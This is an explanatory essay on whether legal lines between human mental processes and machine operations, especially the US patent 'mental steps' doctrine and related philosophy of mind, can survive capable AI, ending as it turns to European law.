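# Legal lines between mental processes and machine operations, and whether they can survive capable AI

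## Mental acts in law and theories of mind

Many legal rules depend on whether a human mind or a machine did something. In the United States, nobody can patent a process that people could carry out in their heads, and only a human can be an inventor. Courts treat what a witness says differently from what an instrument prints. Guilt often depends on what the defendant knew or intended. Judges and legislators worked out most of these rules when the machines they dealt with were tools, and seldom had to decide whether a machine could think. AI systems that calculate, assess arguments and act on the results make that question harder to avoid.

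Patent law shows the difficulty most clearly. In 2014 a federal court in Delaware considered a patent on a way of running a telephone network, in which a computer checked data about a request and determined whether the user first had to accept a prompt. Fenwick's *The Mind as Computer Metaphor*, a law firm's 2016 critique of such rulings, quotes the court as reasoning that the claim centered on a decision, which is "a basic mental process upon which everyone relies". The court thus treated a step performed by a computer as a mental process. Yet in deciding who invented something, American courts hold that a computer cannot conceive an invention, because conception (forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention) must take place in a human mind.

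The Delaware court found only that the telephone network's step was of a kind that people perform in their minds, not that the network had a mind, so there is no direct contradiction here. But both claims use the same vocabulary, which makes them easy to confuse.

### Why lawyers use mental words

Mental words serve different purposes in different branches of law. In patent law, they limit monopolies. A patent lets its owner stop other people from using an invention for years, so if someone could patent a way of comparing two figures or weighing two options, a person might infringe it simply by thinking. In the law of evidence, they help lawyers test testimony. A witness who reports that the light was red may have seen badly, remembered wrongly, spoken loosely or lied, and cross-examination is a way of finding out which. In criminal law and much of the law of civil wrongs, courts use them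 to assign blame. A driver who runs over and kills someone on purpose is a murderer, while the same movement of the car may be an accident if the driver didn't intend it.

These purposes raise different questions. A judge who worries about monopoly asks which steps people must remain free to take, and the answer doesn't depend on how the machine works inside. A judge who assigns blame asks about the particular defendant's mind. A capable machine could therefore undermine one rule without affecting another, even if both contain the word "mental".

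### Functionalism

Whether a machine could have the states that these words name is a question for the philosophy of mind. Functionalism, the view most favorable to machine minds, defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its links to other states, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. On this account, any creature with a state in that role is in pain, whether it runs on neurons or on silicon.

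The best-known early version of the view is in Hilary Putnam's 1967 paper *The Nature of Mental States*. Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He modelled the organism as a probabilistic automaton, a device with a set of internal states and a table that gives the probability of each next state and each output for every combination of current state and sensory input.

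The rival view at the time was that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. Putnam objected that every creature able to feel pain would then need a brain capable of that same state, including mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any life on other planets that feels pain. Mammals and octopuses evolved along separate lines, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one psychological state they share, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in each. A single such case would refute the claim that all psychological states are brain states. Hungry animals are then more likely to have their organisation in common than their chemistry. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that the same mental state can occur in different materials. Putnam presented his argument as an empirical hypothesis, and allowed that parallel evolution might have produced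 a single physical basis for pain, much as it produced very similar eyes in octopuses and mammals.

Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* illustrates a machine table with a simple vending machine that sells a Coke for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten).

| | Machine in state S1 | Machine in state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel goes in | No output; go to S2 | A Coke; go to S1 |
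| Dime goes in | A Coke; stay in S1 | A Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

The table contains nothing about gears or chips. S1 and S2 are whatever states stand in these relations to the coins, the drinks and each other. Functionalists of the simplest sort hold that wanting something is a state of this general kind in a vastly larger table, though nobody supposes that this machine wants a dime when it is in S1.

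The inner states are what separate functionalism from behaviourism, the older view that a mental state is just a disposition to behave in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a man who believes that it will rain and leaves his umbrella at home, because he likes singing in the rain. His belief leads to behaviour only in combination with his other mental states, so a functionalist writes those combinations into the definition. Block shows how this works with a deliberately crude theory: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. The definition then reads:

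*x* is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes both "ouch" and F₂, F₂ causes brow wrinkling, and *x* is in F₁.

The words "pain" and "worry" no longer appear in the definition, which mentions only causes and effects. Block objects that an engineer could easily build a device with artificial skin, a movable brow and a recorded "ouch" that fits the definition and feels nothing. Functionalists answer that the theory was too crude and that a sufficiently rich one would leave nothing out. Putnam himself later gave up the computational version of functionalism, and Fenwick quotes his 1988 verdict that it "cannot be correct".

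### The case against functionalism

Anti-functionalists hold that a mind needs something besides the right function, such as consciousness or a living brain. John Searle argued for this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) with the thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He follows the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to those he receives, identifying them by shape alone. Even if the rules are so good that people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, he still understands no Chinese. Yet he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not by itself enough for understanding.

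The most common reply is that Searle is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and since he still would not understand Chinese, he concludes that the system would not either. A functionalist should resist this step, because it assumes that if a person lacks an ability, no process inside that person can have it, which is close to the point in dispute. Searle's view is also narrower than people often think. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that do, but he denied that a program is enough without causal powers equal to the brain's.

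Block's objection concerns experience more than understanding. Suppose the government of China gives each of a billion citizens a two-way radio and one simple instruction: when this state is displayed and that signal arrives, send this output and change the state. Together they control an artificial body, and for an hour they realise the same machine table as a particular human being. If each mental state is a state in the table, the arrangement has that person's mental states, including pains. It is very doubtful that being this arrangement feels like anything, so it is doubtful that pain is a state in a machine table. Block calls this the Absent Qualia Argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience).

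Block concedes that intuition is a poor guide here, since a lump of grey matter does not look capable of feeling either. He still trusts it, for two reasons. We know from our own case that brains can have experiences, but we don't know this about a system of a billion people with radios. And the system's designers built it to mimic us, which explains its screams and winces without assuming that it feels pain. David Chalmers defends the contrary principle, that the same fine-grained organisation brings the same experience, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He asks what would happen if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that did the same job. The person would go on insisting that nothing had changed. If experience had in fact been fading, a rational person would be badly wrong about their own mind with nothing malfunctioning, which Chalmers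 finds hard to believe.

Block's point about mimicry applies with some force to language models. Developers train them on human writing, which can readily explain a model's statement that it intended or regretted something, even if it did neither. Such a statement is therefore weaker evidence of a mental state, though this does not prove that the model has none.

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, proposed predicting a thing's behaviour by taking what he called the intentional stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his method, which is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs. The method works on people and animals, and sometimes even on a thermostat, an example mentioned in the London Review of Books' *Dennett’s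 Ark*. Dennett further claimed that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts well really is a believer, in the fullest sense. Searle, who also considered thermostats, thought that such talk was only metaphor, which comes naturally because people see their tools as extensions of their own purposes. Jurors use something like Dennett's method whenever they infer a defendant's intention from conduct, but they can do so without accepting his claim about what counts as a believer.

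### Same outputs, same steps, same state

Legal arguments about machines often conflate three claims that philosophers distinguish: that a machine and a person give the same outputs for the same inputs, that they go through the same steps to produce those outputs, and that they are in the same mental state. Only the third is a functionalist claim about minds, and only if it is made because the machine and the person share a functional organisation.

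Two systems can produce the same outputs through different steps. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up a suitable continuation. It would answer questions as an intelligent person does, but only by retrieval. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes this in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepting that the machine lacks intelligence but attributing this to its linguistic behaviour.

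Whether two systems take the same steps depends on how much detail the description includes. Fenwick explains that a person multiplies nine by eight by turning the figures into words and recalling a line of the multiplication table, while a computer performs dozens of operations at the level of logic gates. The two do the same thing if the description is just "multiply nine by eight", but have almost nothing in common when described in any more detail. In *Gottschalk v. Benson*, the Supreme Court's 1972 case on a method of converting numerals, the United States Solicitor General argued that the computer's functions were "the same procedures which a human being would perform". Fenwick traces this argument to functionalism and rejects it based on the neuroscience of arithmetic.

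The neuroscience is irrelevant to much of patent law. A patent describes its steps at a level that a reader can follow, and whether someone could follow them with pen and paper does not depend on how neurons multiply. Fenwick concedes that functionalism does not require brains and computers to use the same procedure for a given sum. Its stronger objection is about the level of description, since a human can always perform a claim once a court has reduced it to "a decision". The essay also argues that a human programmer first thought of practically every algorithm a computer runs, but this is less convincing now that AI systems acquire most of their working procedures in training.

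Showing that a computer follows the same steps as a person also does not settle whether it has mental states. Searle lets the man in the Chinese room follow any program one likes, and still denies that the man understands. He says expressly that his point is not that two machines can reach the same answers by different methods. So a lawyer can accept that a computer carries out exactly the steps a human analyst would, and can call those steps a mental process in patent law, without taking a view on whether the computer has a mind.

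### Four kinds of legal rule

The rules that separate minds from machines fall into four broad kinds. Courts do not use the terms "function test" and "human-source test", which are labels adopted here for convenience.

| Kind of rule | What settles the matter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function test | What someone or something did, whether a person or a machine did it | Comparing two sets of data can be a mental process even when a computer does the comparing |
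| Human-source test | An act of a human being, however well a machine does the same thing | Only a human being can conceive an invention |
| Attribution rule | The state of mind of a person or company behind the machine, which fills the gap where the machine's own would be | A court that has to decide what trading software "knew" looks to what its programmer knew |
| Objective standard | A comparison with what a reasonable person would do, without asking what anyone thought | A driver who brakes too late is negligent if a careful driver would have braked sooner |

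A legislature can adopt a function test without accepting functionalism. Suppose it requires a lender to check every loan application for arithmetical errors and lets software do the checking. The legislators may want accurate applications at low cost and have no opinion on whether software understands arithmetic. A functionalist can likewise support a human-source test. A legislator who is convinced that machines can think may still reserve a decision for people, because people can lose their jobs over it or because the rule is meant to reward human effort. Identifying a theory of mind behind a rule therefore requires the reasons that judges and legislators gave for it, since the rule's form does not reveal one.

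### What AI systems can evaluate and judge in late 2026

The strain on these rules depends on what machines can do, which differs sharply between work that is easy to check and work that isn't. On checkable work, the best systems have reached the level of experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert in its speciality about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to write and run code, got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under three dollars a problem. Without web search, it got 46 right.

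The graders at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had set the problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The figures come from a single run and cover only final answers, so they are evidence that the outputs match, but not that the model reasons as a physicist would. Known techniques could solve these problems, but AI agents have also solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, as Chandra and colleagues note.

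Agents seem weaker at choosing what to work on. Chandra and colleagues report from their own experience, not from measurement, that agents lack the "taste" by which physicists recognise an interesting problem, and are poor at switching to a more tractable question when the original is too hard. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers outright.

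Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented new results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of METR's tasks called for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scoring arguments is closer than physics is to the daily work of judges and patent examiners, who also have to decide which of two cases is better without an answer key.

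## American patents: processes a human mind could perform

Section 101 of the American Patent Act allows patents on new and useful processes, machines, manufactures and compositions of matter. Judges have added exceptions for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, and they treat mental processes as one kind of abstract idea. Lawyers call this the mental steps doctrine. It was much narrower at first, but judges now apply it as a test of function, so a computer can carry out a "mental process" without anyone supposing that it has a mind.

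### From steps people did perform to steps they could

For a generation, courts looked at who or what would carry out a step. Sachs (2016), the patent lawyer who wrote the Fenwick series, begins with *In re Heritage* (1945), a case about coating fibre board to absorb sound. The method was to coat samples with different amounts of material, test how much sound each absorbed, pick one in the right range and use the same amount on later boards. The application described no machine that could pick the sample, so a worker had to use judgment. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, which then heard these appeals, therefore refused the claims as a mental process of selection. It decided *In re Abrams* (1951) on the same basis, because the applicant had disclosed no apparatus for the steps and a person would have to perform them.

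Computers could carry out processes that people had performed in their heads. *In re Prater* (1969) concerned a method for choosing which peaks in a mass spectrum to use when calculating the composition of a gas mixture, so as to keep the error small. The applicants disclosed apparatus that did the whole job without human help, and the court thought this enough to take the process outside the mental steps doctrine. It still rejected the method claim because the claim was broad enough to cover someone doing the calculations with pencil and paper, which the applicants didn't regard as their invention.

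An applicant could fix that problem by writing the machine into the claim. A few months later, in *In re Bernhart* (1969), the court allowed claims to a programmed computer and plotter that drew a solid object from any chosen angle. The judges declined to call this a mental process because that "would require us to hold that a human mind is a digital computer". In *In re Mahoney* (1970), which concerned synchronising a receiver with a stream of bits, the court knew of no way a mind could operate on such signals.

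Judge Rich went further in *In re Musgrave* (1970), a case about correcting seismic recordings for timing errors caused by soil. He held that a process does not become unpatentable merely because someone could also carry out its steps mentally. His test was whether the process belonged to the "technological arts", a standard similar to the European one. Judge Baldwin agreed with the result and thought that very little of the mental steps doctrine remained, but he expected trouble over what "technological arts" meant.

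### *Gottschalk v. Benson* and *CyberSource*

The Supreme Court returned to the question in 1972. Gary Benson and Arthur Tabbot had claimed a method of converting numbers from binary-coded decimal to pure binary. Binary-coded decimal represents each decimal digit with its own group of four bits. Since 5 is 0101 and 3 is 0011, 53 becomes 0101 0011. Pure binary represents the whole number as a sum of powers of two, so 53, which is 32 + 16 + 4 + 1, becomes 110101.

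The usual way to convert a two-digit number from binary-coded decimal to binary is to multiply the tens digit by ten and add the ones digit. Benson and Tabbot's method reaches the same answer by testing and adding bits. The computer takes the ones group as its running total and works through the tens group from right to left. For each 1 in the tens group, it adds two 1s to the total, one place and three places to the left of that position. These are worth two and eight times the original bit's usual value, which together make the required ten.

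| Bit of the tens group (0101), from the right | Amount added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0011 (3) |
| 1 | 1010 (10) | 1101 (13) |
| 0 | Nothing | 1101 (13) |
| 1 | 101000 (40) | 110101 (53) |
| 0 | Nothing | 110101 (53) |

Anyone who can add can do this on paper. The lower court had allowed the claims, noting that people were unlikely to do by hand what was useful only when done in thousandths or millionths of a second. The Supreme Court reversed. Fenwick quotes two of its remarks, that a digital computer does arithmetic "as a person would do it by head and hand" and that the conversion "can be done mentally". The first is about how computers work and is open to dispute, but the second is plainly true, as the table shows.

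The decision rested mainly on a different ground, which lawyers call preemption. Justice Douglas reasoned that the formula had no substantial practical use except in a digital computer, so a patent on using it there would in effect be a patent on the formula itself. He also listed mental processes among "the basic tools of scientific and technological work", which nobody may patent.

The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which has heard patent appeals since 1982, made "can be done mentally" into a test in *CyberSource v. Retail Decisions* (2011). The patent covered a method of checking an online card payment for fraud by collecting information about other payments from the same internet address, building a "map" of the card numbers used, and using the map to decide whether the payment was valid. The court observed that the map could be a handwritten list and that a person could decide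 by looking at it. This part of the ruling is consistent with *Prater*, because the claim was broad enough to cover a clerk with a pencil.

But CyberSource had also claimed a storage medium containing a program for the method, and nobody can infringe that claim in their head. The court struck it down too, treating it as the same method in another form. The judges in *Prater* had asked whether the claim covered a person's thinking, but after *CyberSource*, even a claim that covers only machines can fail because a person could do the same job mentally.

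Sachs calls these the factual and fictional forms of the doctrine. He counted 175 federal decisions striking down patents under section 101 between June 2014 and March 2016, and 24% of them relied on mental steps. The patents covered fields as varied as chip design, database security and microbiology.

### The *Alice* test and the word "practically"

The two-step test that courts now use comes from *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). The patent in that case covered a computerised middleman for financial trades, which reduced the risk that one side would pay and the other would not. At step one, a judge decides whether the claim is "directed to" an ineligible concept, such as an abstract idea. If it is, the judge moves to step two and looks for an "inventive concept", an element or combination of elements that turns the idea into a patentable application. Adding a generic computer does not meet this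 requirement.

The Supreme Court declined to define "abstract idea", so judges mostly compare new claims with old ones. The results favor challengers. Iverson (2026), in *Recent Developments in Subject Matter Eligibility Guidance and Case Law*, counted 21 cases since February 2018 in which the Federal Circuit found eligible subject matter and 39 in which it found the subject matter ineligible. The count covers section 101 as a whole, not just mental processes.

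Examiners at the Patent Office apply a version of the test that adds an important word, "practically". Kim (2025), the office's deputy commissioner, explained it to examiners in software and AI on August 4, 2025, in *Reminders on evaluating subject matter eligibility of claims under 35 U.S.C. 101*. Kim wrote that a claim recites a mental process when it contains a step that a person can practically perform in the mind, including "observations, evaluations, judgments, and opinions", but not when the human mind is not equipped for the step. Kim warned examiners not to stretch the category beyond this, and added that it excludes AI steps that a mind cannot practically perform.

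The Federal Circuit supported this idea in *SRI v. Cisco* (2019), when it upheld a patent on detecting intruders in a computer network, partly because the human mind is not equipped to monitor a network and analyse its packets of data. The patent office's worked examples show where examiners draw the line, and Mondaq's *AI Patent Eligibility 2025* describes two operations from an example on speech. In the office's view, the mind cannot produce a speech waveform from a cluster of numbers, but it can sort vectors (lists of numbers) into clusters, because a person could pick out groups of vectors and assign them mentally.

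A claim that contains a mental process can still be eligible. The examiner next considers whether the claim as a whole puts the abstract idea to practical use, for instance by improving the working of a computer or some other technology. Claiming a particular way of reaching an outcome, rather than only the outcome, helps the applicant. Kim told examiners that in a close case they should reject a claim only if it is more likely than not to be ineligible.

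One of Kim's comparisons, by contrast, favors the less detailed claim. A claim to training a neural network "in a first stage using the first training set" recites no abstract idea, although training involves a lot of mathematics. A claim to training one with backpropagation and gradient descent, the standard methods for working out how to adjust a network and making the adjustments, does recite one because it names the calculations. An applicant who discloses more about the method therefore faces more scrutiny at the outset, which is odd in a system meant to reward people for explaining how things work.

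### *Oasis Tooling v. Siemens*

On February 26, 2026, the Federal Circuit decided a case about tools for designing computer chips and did not rely on the word "practically". Engineers build a chip design from smaller parts called cells, which often come from different companies and are written in different design languages. Existing tools could not recognise that two cells did the same thing if their files expressed it differently. Oasis Tooling held patents on a solution to this problem and sued Siemens and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries.

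Claim 14, the representative claim, covers a device with a processor, a memory and several software parts. A parser reads a design file and builds syntax trees, diagrams of the file's grammatical structure. A "normalizer" divides the file into a header and cells and puts them into a standard form, so that differences with no effect on the circuit matter less. A "digester" calculates a digest, in effect a short fingerprint, for each chosen portion. A "comparer" compares the fingerprints from two files, and a "reporter" summarises what matches and what doesn't.

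In *Oasis Tooling, Inc. v. Siemens Industry Software Inc.*, Judge Lourie (2026), writing for a panel of three, ruled against the claim in two paragraphs. At step one, he described it as a device for analysing data to find similarities and differences between chip designs. He held that the claim was directed to an abstract idea because a human mind can perform that function. He called it "immaterial" that minds cannot parse, standardise and digest the data as a computer does. At step two, he found no inventive concept, because the patent gave no specifics about the computer components, and using generic ones to standardise and compare data is not inventive.

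Borella, a critic of the doctrine, objected that the court had held in consecutive sentences that people can do what the patent claims and that they can't. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because people can compare two chip designs, though not by computing digests of enormous files. The ability to compare was enough for Lourie because he had already described the claim in terms general enough to fit what people can do. Borella's objection to that description, which by his count reduced 255 words of claim to 16, is stronger. Lourie gave no reason for choosing that level of detail, and the choice almost settled the result.

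He did cite authority for "immaterial". In *Content Extraction v. Wells Fargo* (2014), the owner of a patent on reading scanned documents argued that no mind could make sense of the stream of bits from a scanner. The Federal Circuit answered that the claims in *Alice* had also required a computer to process streams of bits, and had still failed. This is a good answer to an argument about the form of the data. Every computer handles data in a form that people can't, so if that were enough, no program could ever be a mental process. The answer is weaker when the claimed steps are themselves unlike anything an engineer would do, such as reducing two circuits to fingerprints before comparing them by eye.

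Oasis planned to build its appeal on that difference. Oasis Tooling's *Application for Extension of Time* (2026) relies on *McRO v. Bandai* (2016), in which the Federal Circuit upheld a patent on animating the lips and faces of speaking characters. Animators had done this by eye, while the patented method used rules about sequences of speech sounds. Oasis reads the case to mean that nobody can patent having a computer follow the process people used, but that a distinct process for automating the same task is eligible. It argues that its own process was distinct. In a petition for rehearing, summarised in Fed Circuit Blog's *Oasis Tooling, Inc. v. Siemens Industry Software Inc.*, the company had also asked whether judges must address the evidence on whether a combination of steps was conventional.

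The Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case on May 15, 2026. The Chief Justice then gave Oasis until October 12 to ask the Supreme Court to take it, according to the Court's docket in *Oasis Tooling, Inc., Applicant v. Siemens Industry Software Inc., et al* (2026). It is unclear whether Oasis did so.

The Supreme Court has shown little interest in the subject. On May 18 it declined to hear an appeal by USAA, a financial company. USAA had won verdicts totalling $222.9 million on its patents for scanning cheques by phone before the Federal Circuit found the patents abstract. It had argued that judges have "no principled way" of identifying an abstract idea, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes On USAA Bid to Save Check Deposit Patents* (2026). On November 16 the Court refused two more petitions about computer-related inventions, according to Brachmann's *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions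 Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis* (2026).

*Oasis* is nonprecedential, so later panels need not follow it, and patent owners can still rely on *SRI*. But the two standards are hard to reconcile. An examiner who follows Kim could decide that nobody can practically compute the digests and allow a claim like claim 14, though an examiner who pictures two ten-line files might not. Years later, a court that follows Lourie could invalidate the patent without considering whether a person could practically compute the digests, because the office's guidance does not bind judges.

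### Machine learning

Two decisions from 2025 deal with AI directly, and neither depends much on what a human mind can do. In *Recentive v. Fox*, the Federal Circuit considered patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations should show. People had long done both jobs. Recentive did not claim to have invented a new kind of machine learning, but argued that applying the technique to a new field was enough. The court held that using generic machine learning on new data is ineligible for a patent unless the patent discloses an improvement to the machine-learning models themselves. Repeatedly training a model on fresh data did not count as an improvement, because that is how machine learning works.

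Recentive petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that the Federal Circuit had ignored preemption and created a categorical bar (Fed Circuit Blog's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp.* lists the petition's questions). The Court denied the petition on December 8, 2025, according to Law360's *High Court Rejects Bid To Consider Federal Circuit 1st Impression AI Patent* (2025).

*Recentive* also limits how much *McRO* helps AI companies. A trained model rarely reaches its answers by the steps a person would use, so if using a different process were enough for patent eligibility, nearly every application of machine learning would qualify. McRO, the company, could write down its rules and claim them, but the developer of a neural network usually doesn't know what procedure the network has learned. The developer can claim the training method or the task, but can hardly claim the learned procedure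 as a specific process when nobody has yet described it.

*Ex parte Desjardins* gives an example of an improvement to a model. A neural network that learns a new task tends to lose its skill at earlier ones. The applicants, from Google DeepMind, sought to patent a way of adjusting the network's parameters for the new task while protecting its performance on the earlier ones. The Patent Office's appeal board objected on its own initiative that the method was abstract. On September 26, 2025, a review panel that included the office's director withdrew the objection. The panel agreed that the claims recited mathematics but found that they improved how the model itself worked.

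The office made the decision precedential on November 4, and a month later *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added it to the examiners' manual. The changes listed in Fish & Richardson's *USPTO Adds Desjardins to MPEP Subject Matter Eligibility Guidance* include a warning against viewing claims so generally that meaningful technical details look like generic computer parts. Lourie's one-phrase description of claim 14 is a fair example of the overgeneralizing that examiners must now avoid.

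The panel's reasons were partly economic. Morrison Foerster's *USPTO Puts Subject Matter Eligibility Declarations in the Spotlight* quotes the panel's warning that "categorically excluding AI innovations" would put American leadership in AI at risk. The USPTO has since reminded applicants that they can file sworn evidence on eligibility, and it lists a memorandum of April 30, 2026 as its latest advice on how to do so. One obvious use would be an expert's statement that nobody could do the claimed calculation by hand.

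### Does the doctrine mistake the mind for a computer?

Fenwick's main argument is that the modern doctrine grew out of a false belief about computers. In *Benson*, the Solicitor General supported the "same procedures" argument by quoting a 1964 book, *Understanding Digital Computers*, which compared a computer's arithmetic with sums done by hand. Four decades later, the book's author, Benrey, complained in a brief to the Court in *Alice* that the quotation was partial and out of context.

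The doctrine does not depend on the quotation, however. Douglas's argument about preemption would work just as well if computers did arithmetic in a completely different way from people. *CyberSource* requires only that a person could do the claimed job, regardless of how the computer does it. *Benson* did include an assertion about identical steps, but the test that developed from the case compares results, at whatever level of detail a judge chooses. No court has had to adopt functionalism to apply it.

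Fenwick's better argument comes from the history of calculating machines. Between 1900 and 1960 the Patent Office issued more than 2,300 patents on mechanical computing devices, and no federal court held such claims ineligible. If a claim were abstract whenever a person could produce the same result, those patents should all have been ineligible, since any clerk can do what an adding machine does. The argument is hard to answer if the rule is as broad as Lourie's wording suggests. It helps Oasis less, because a patent on a particular arrangement of wheels and levers leaves rivals free to build a different adding machine, whereas a patent on any processor that adds would not.

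The usual defence of the doctrine is that nobody should need a licence to think. Patents can create that need in medicine. In *Laboratory Corp. v. Metabolite* (2006), the disputed claim covered testing a patient for homocysteine, an amino acid, and "correlating" a high level with a vitamin deficiency. A doctor who ordered the test and knew what a high result meant would infringe just by drawing the conclusion, and a jury had held the testing company liable for encouraging doctors to infringe. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding it, but Justice Breyer dissented and would have held the claim invalid. The defence explains *Prater* and why CyberSource could not own a method that a clerk could follow, but it does not explain *Oasis*, since nobody can infringe claim 14 without a processor.

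For claims to machines, the better defence is that inventors should own methods, not results. In 1853 the Supreme Court refused Samuel Morse a patent on every use of electric current to print characters at a distance, by whatever means. Borella, despite his criticism, concedes that claim 14 has a similar weakness because it defines its parts by what they accomplish, and he suspects that this doomed it from the start. A chip designer wants a standard form that ignores irrelevant differences, but the claim doesn't specify how to produce one, so a rival who found a better way would probably still infringe.

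If that was the claim's flaw, it had little to do with the human mind. JD Supra's *USPTO – Recent Trends* quotes the *Desjardins* panel's view that the "traditional and appropriate tools" for limiting patents are other parts of the statute, which require an invention to be new, not obvious, and clearly and fully described. Section 101 is still useful to judges, who can use it to end a weak case before an expensive trial, but Oasis's complaint about ignored evidence shows the drawback of deciding cases that way.

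### How AI changes the effect of each version

Every version of the test refers to what humans do or can do, so a given claim should get the same answer however good machines become. But as machines improve, applicants claim different kinds of things. The table shows whether each of three steps counts as mental ("Yes") when a computer performs it.

| Step performed by a computer | Did a person have to do it? | Can a person practically do it? | Could a person do the same job? |
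|---|---|---|---|
| Converting 53 to pure binary | No | Yes | Yes |
| Synthesising speech from a cluster of numbers | No | No | Yes, if a court describes it as reading aloud |
| Deciding which of two arguments is stronger | No | Yes | Yes |

Borella (2025) would go back to the factual test and exclude only inventions that people are actually meant to perform mentally. Fenwick wants the same, arguing that a stored program moved control of a calculation from the operator to the machine. AI agents move more control to the machine, since they also choose which steps to take. But the factual test would exclude less with each task that machines learn, and with AI agents it would exclude very little. The board-maker in *Heritage* lost because only a worker could pick the right sample. Today the application could describe a model that picks the sample, and the selection would no longer be mental.

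The Patent Office treats an operation as a mental process only if a human mind could practically perform it. Temple Law School's *Navigating Patent Eligibility in the Age of AI* (2026) puts complex neural-network operations and multidimensional matrix calculations outside this category. The category includes evaluations and judgments by definition. A program that weighs legal arguments is therefore harder to patent than one that cleans up a noisy recording, although weighing arguments well may be the greater technical achievement, because models have struggled with it. The physics problems on which GPT-6 Astra matched the experts would take a specialist a day or less, so a patent claim to solving them could also count as a mental process.

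Applicants can also easily draft around the line. A language model decides which argument is stronger by multiplying matrices, so an applicant may be able to claim the same event either as a judgment or as multiplications that no mind could manage. The examiner's answer then depends on the level of description, as Lourie's did.

The "could be" version of the test covers almost any analysis. In principle, a person with enough paper could run a neural network by hand. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word or part of a word. At one operation every ten seconds, nonstop, that would take more than 60,000 years. Courts don't need to rely on this hypothetical, because Lourie's approach lets them describe the model as something that reads a document and gives an opinion, which people do every day.

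One argument for this breadth gets stronger as AI improves. Douglas worried in *Benson* that a formula usable only in computers would belong entirely to whoever patented its use there. If people come to do most of their comparing and weighing with AI, a patent on having a machine weigh arguments would restrict how most people think, though it would not stop anyone from thinking. That is a reason to refuse patents on evaluation as such, but not on a particular new technique for evaluating. *Recentive* and *Desjardins* draw the same distinction without referring to the mind.

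### The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act

Congress could settle the question by statute. The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons introduced in 2025, would replace the exceptions judges have created with a short list. The only mental processes it would exclude are those performed solely in the human mind. This exclusion is close to the factual test and narrower than the one in *Prater*, since a process that uses even a pencil might fall outside it. Claim 14 would plainly be eligible, though it could still fail for being obvious or too vaguely described.

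A separate exclusion in the bill also uses the word "practically". It covers processes that are substantially economic, financial, business, social, cultural or artistic, even if they mention a machine, unless nobody could practically perform them without one. It might exclude CyberSource's fraud check, because a clerk with a list of card numbers could carry it out. An AI system that judges loan applications or marks essays would raise the same doubt. In these fields, courts would still have to decide what people can practically do without a machine.

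Supporters say the courts have left Congress no choice. The Council for Innovation Promotion's *Congress Should Pass PERA to Fix What the Supreme Court Unintentionally Broke* (2026), an advocacy paper, notes that the Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to revisit its decisions and that Federal Circuit judges have described being "at a loss". The full Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on July 14, 2026. Most of the resistance was unrelated to software. Some senators feared that wider eligibility would raise healthcare costs, according to Law360's *Patent Eligibility Bill Divides Senators Over Health Costs*, and McDermott (2026), in *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns*, reported that Tillis was open to changes on gene patents. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, when Tillis also leaves the Senate.

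## European and British patents: mental acts and technical character

European judges apply a treaty exclusion for mental acts, whereas American judges created their exclusion for mental processes. Article 52 of the European Patent Convention makes patents available for inventions "in all fields of technology" that are new, can be applied in industry and involve an inventive step, meaning that they would not have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. Paragraph 2 lists things that do not count as inventions, such as mathematical methods and aesthetic creations. Item (c) covers methods for performing mental acts, playing games or doing business, and computer programs. Paragraph 3 narrows the list by excluding these things only to the extent that a patent relates to them "as such". The United Kingdom's Patents Act 1977 contains nearly the same list, and Parliament meant it to have the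 same effect.

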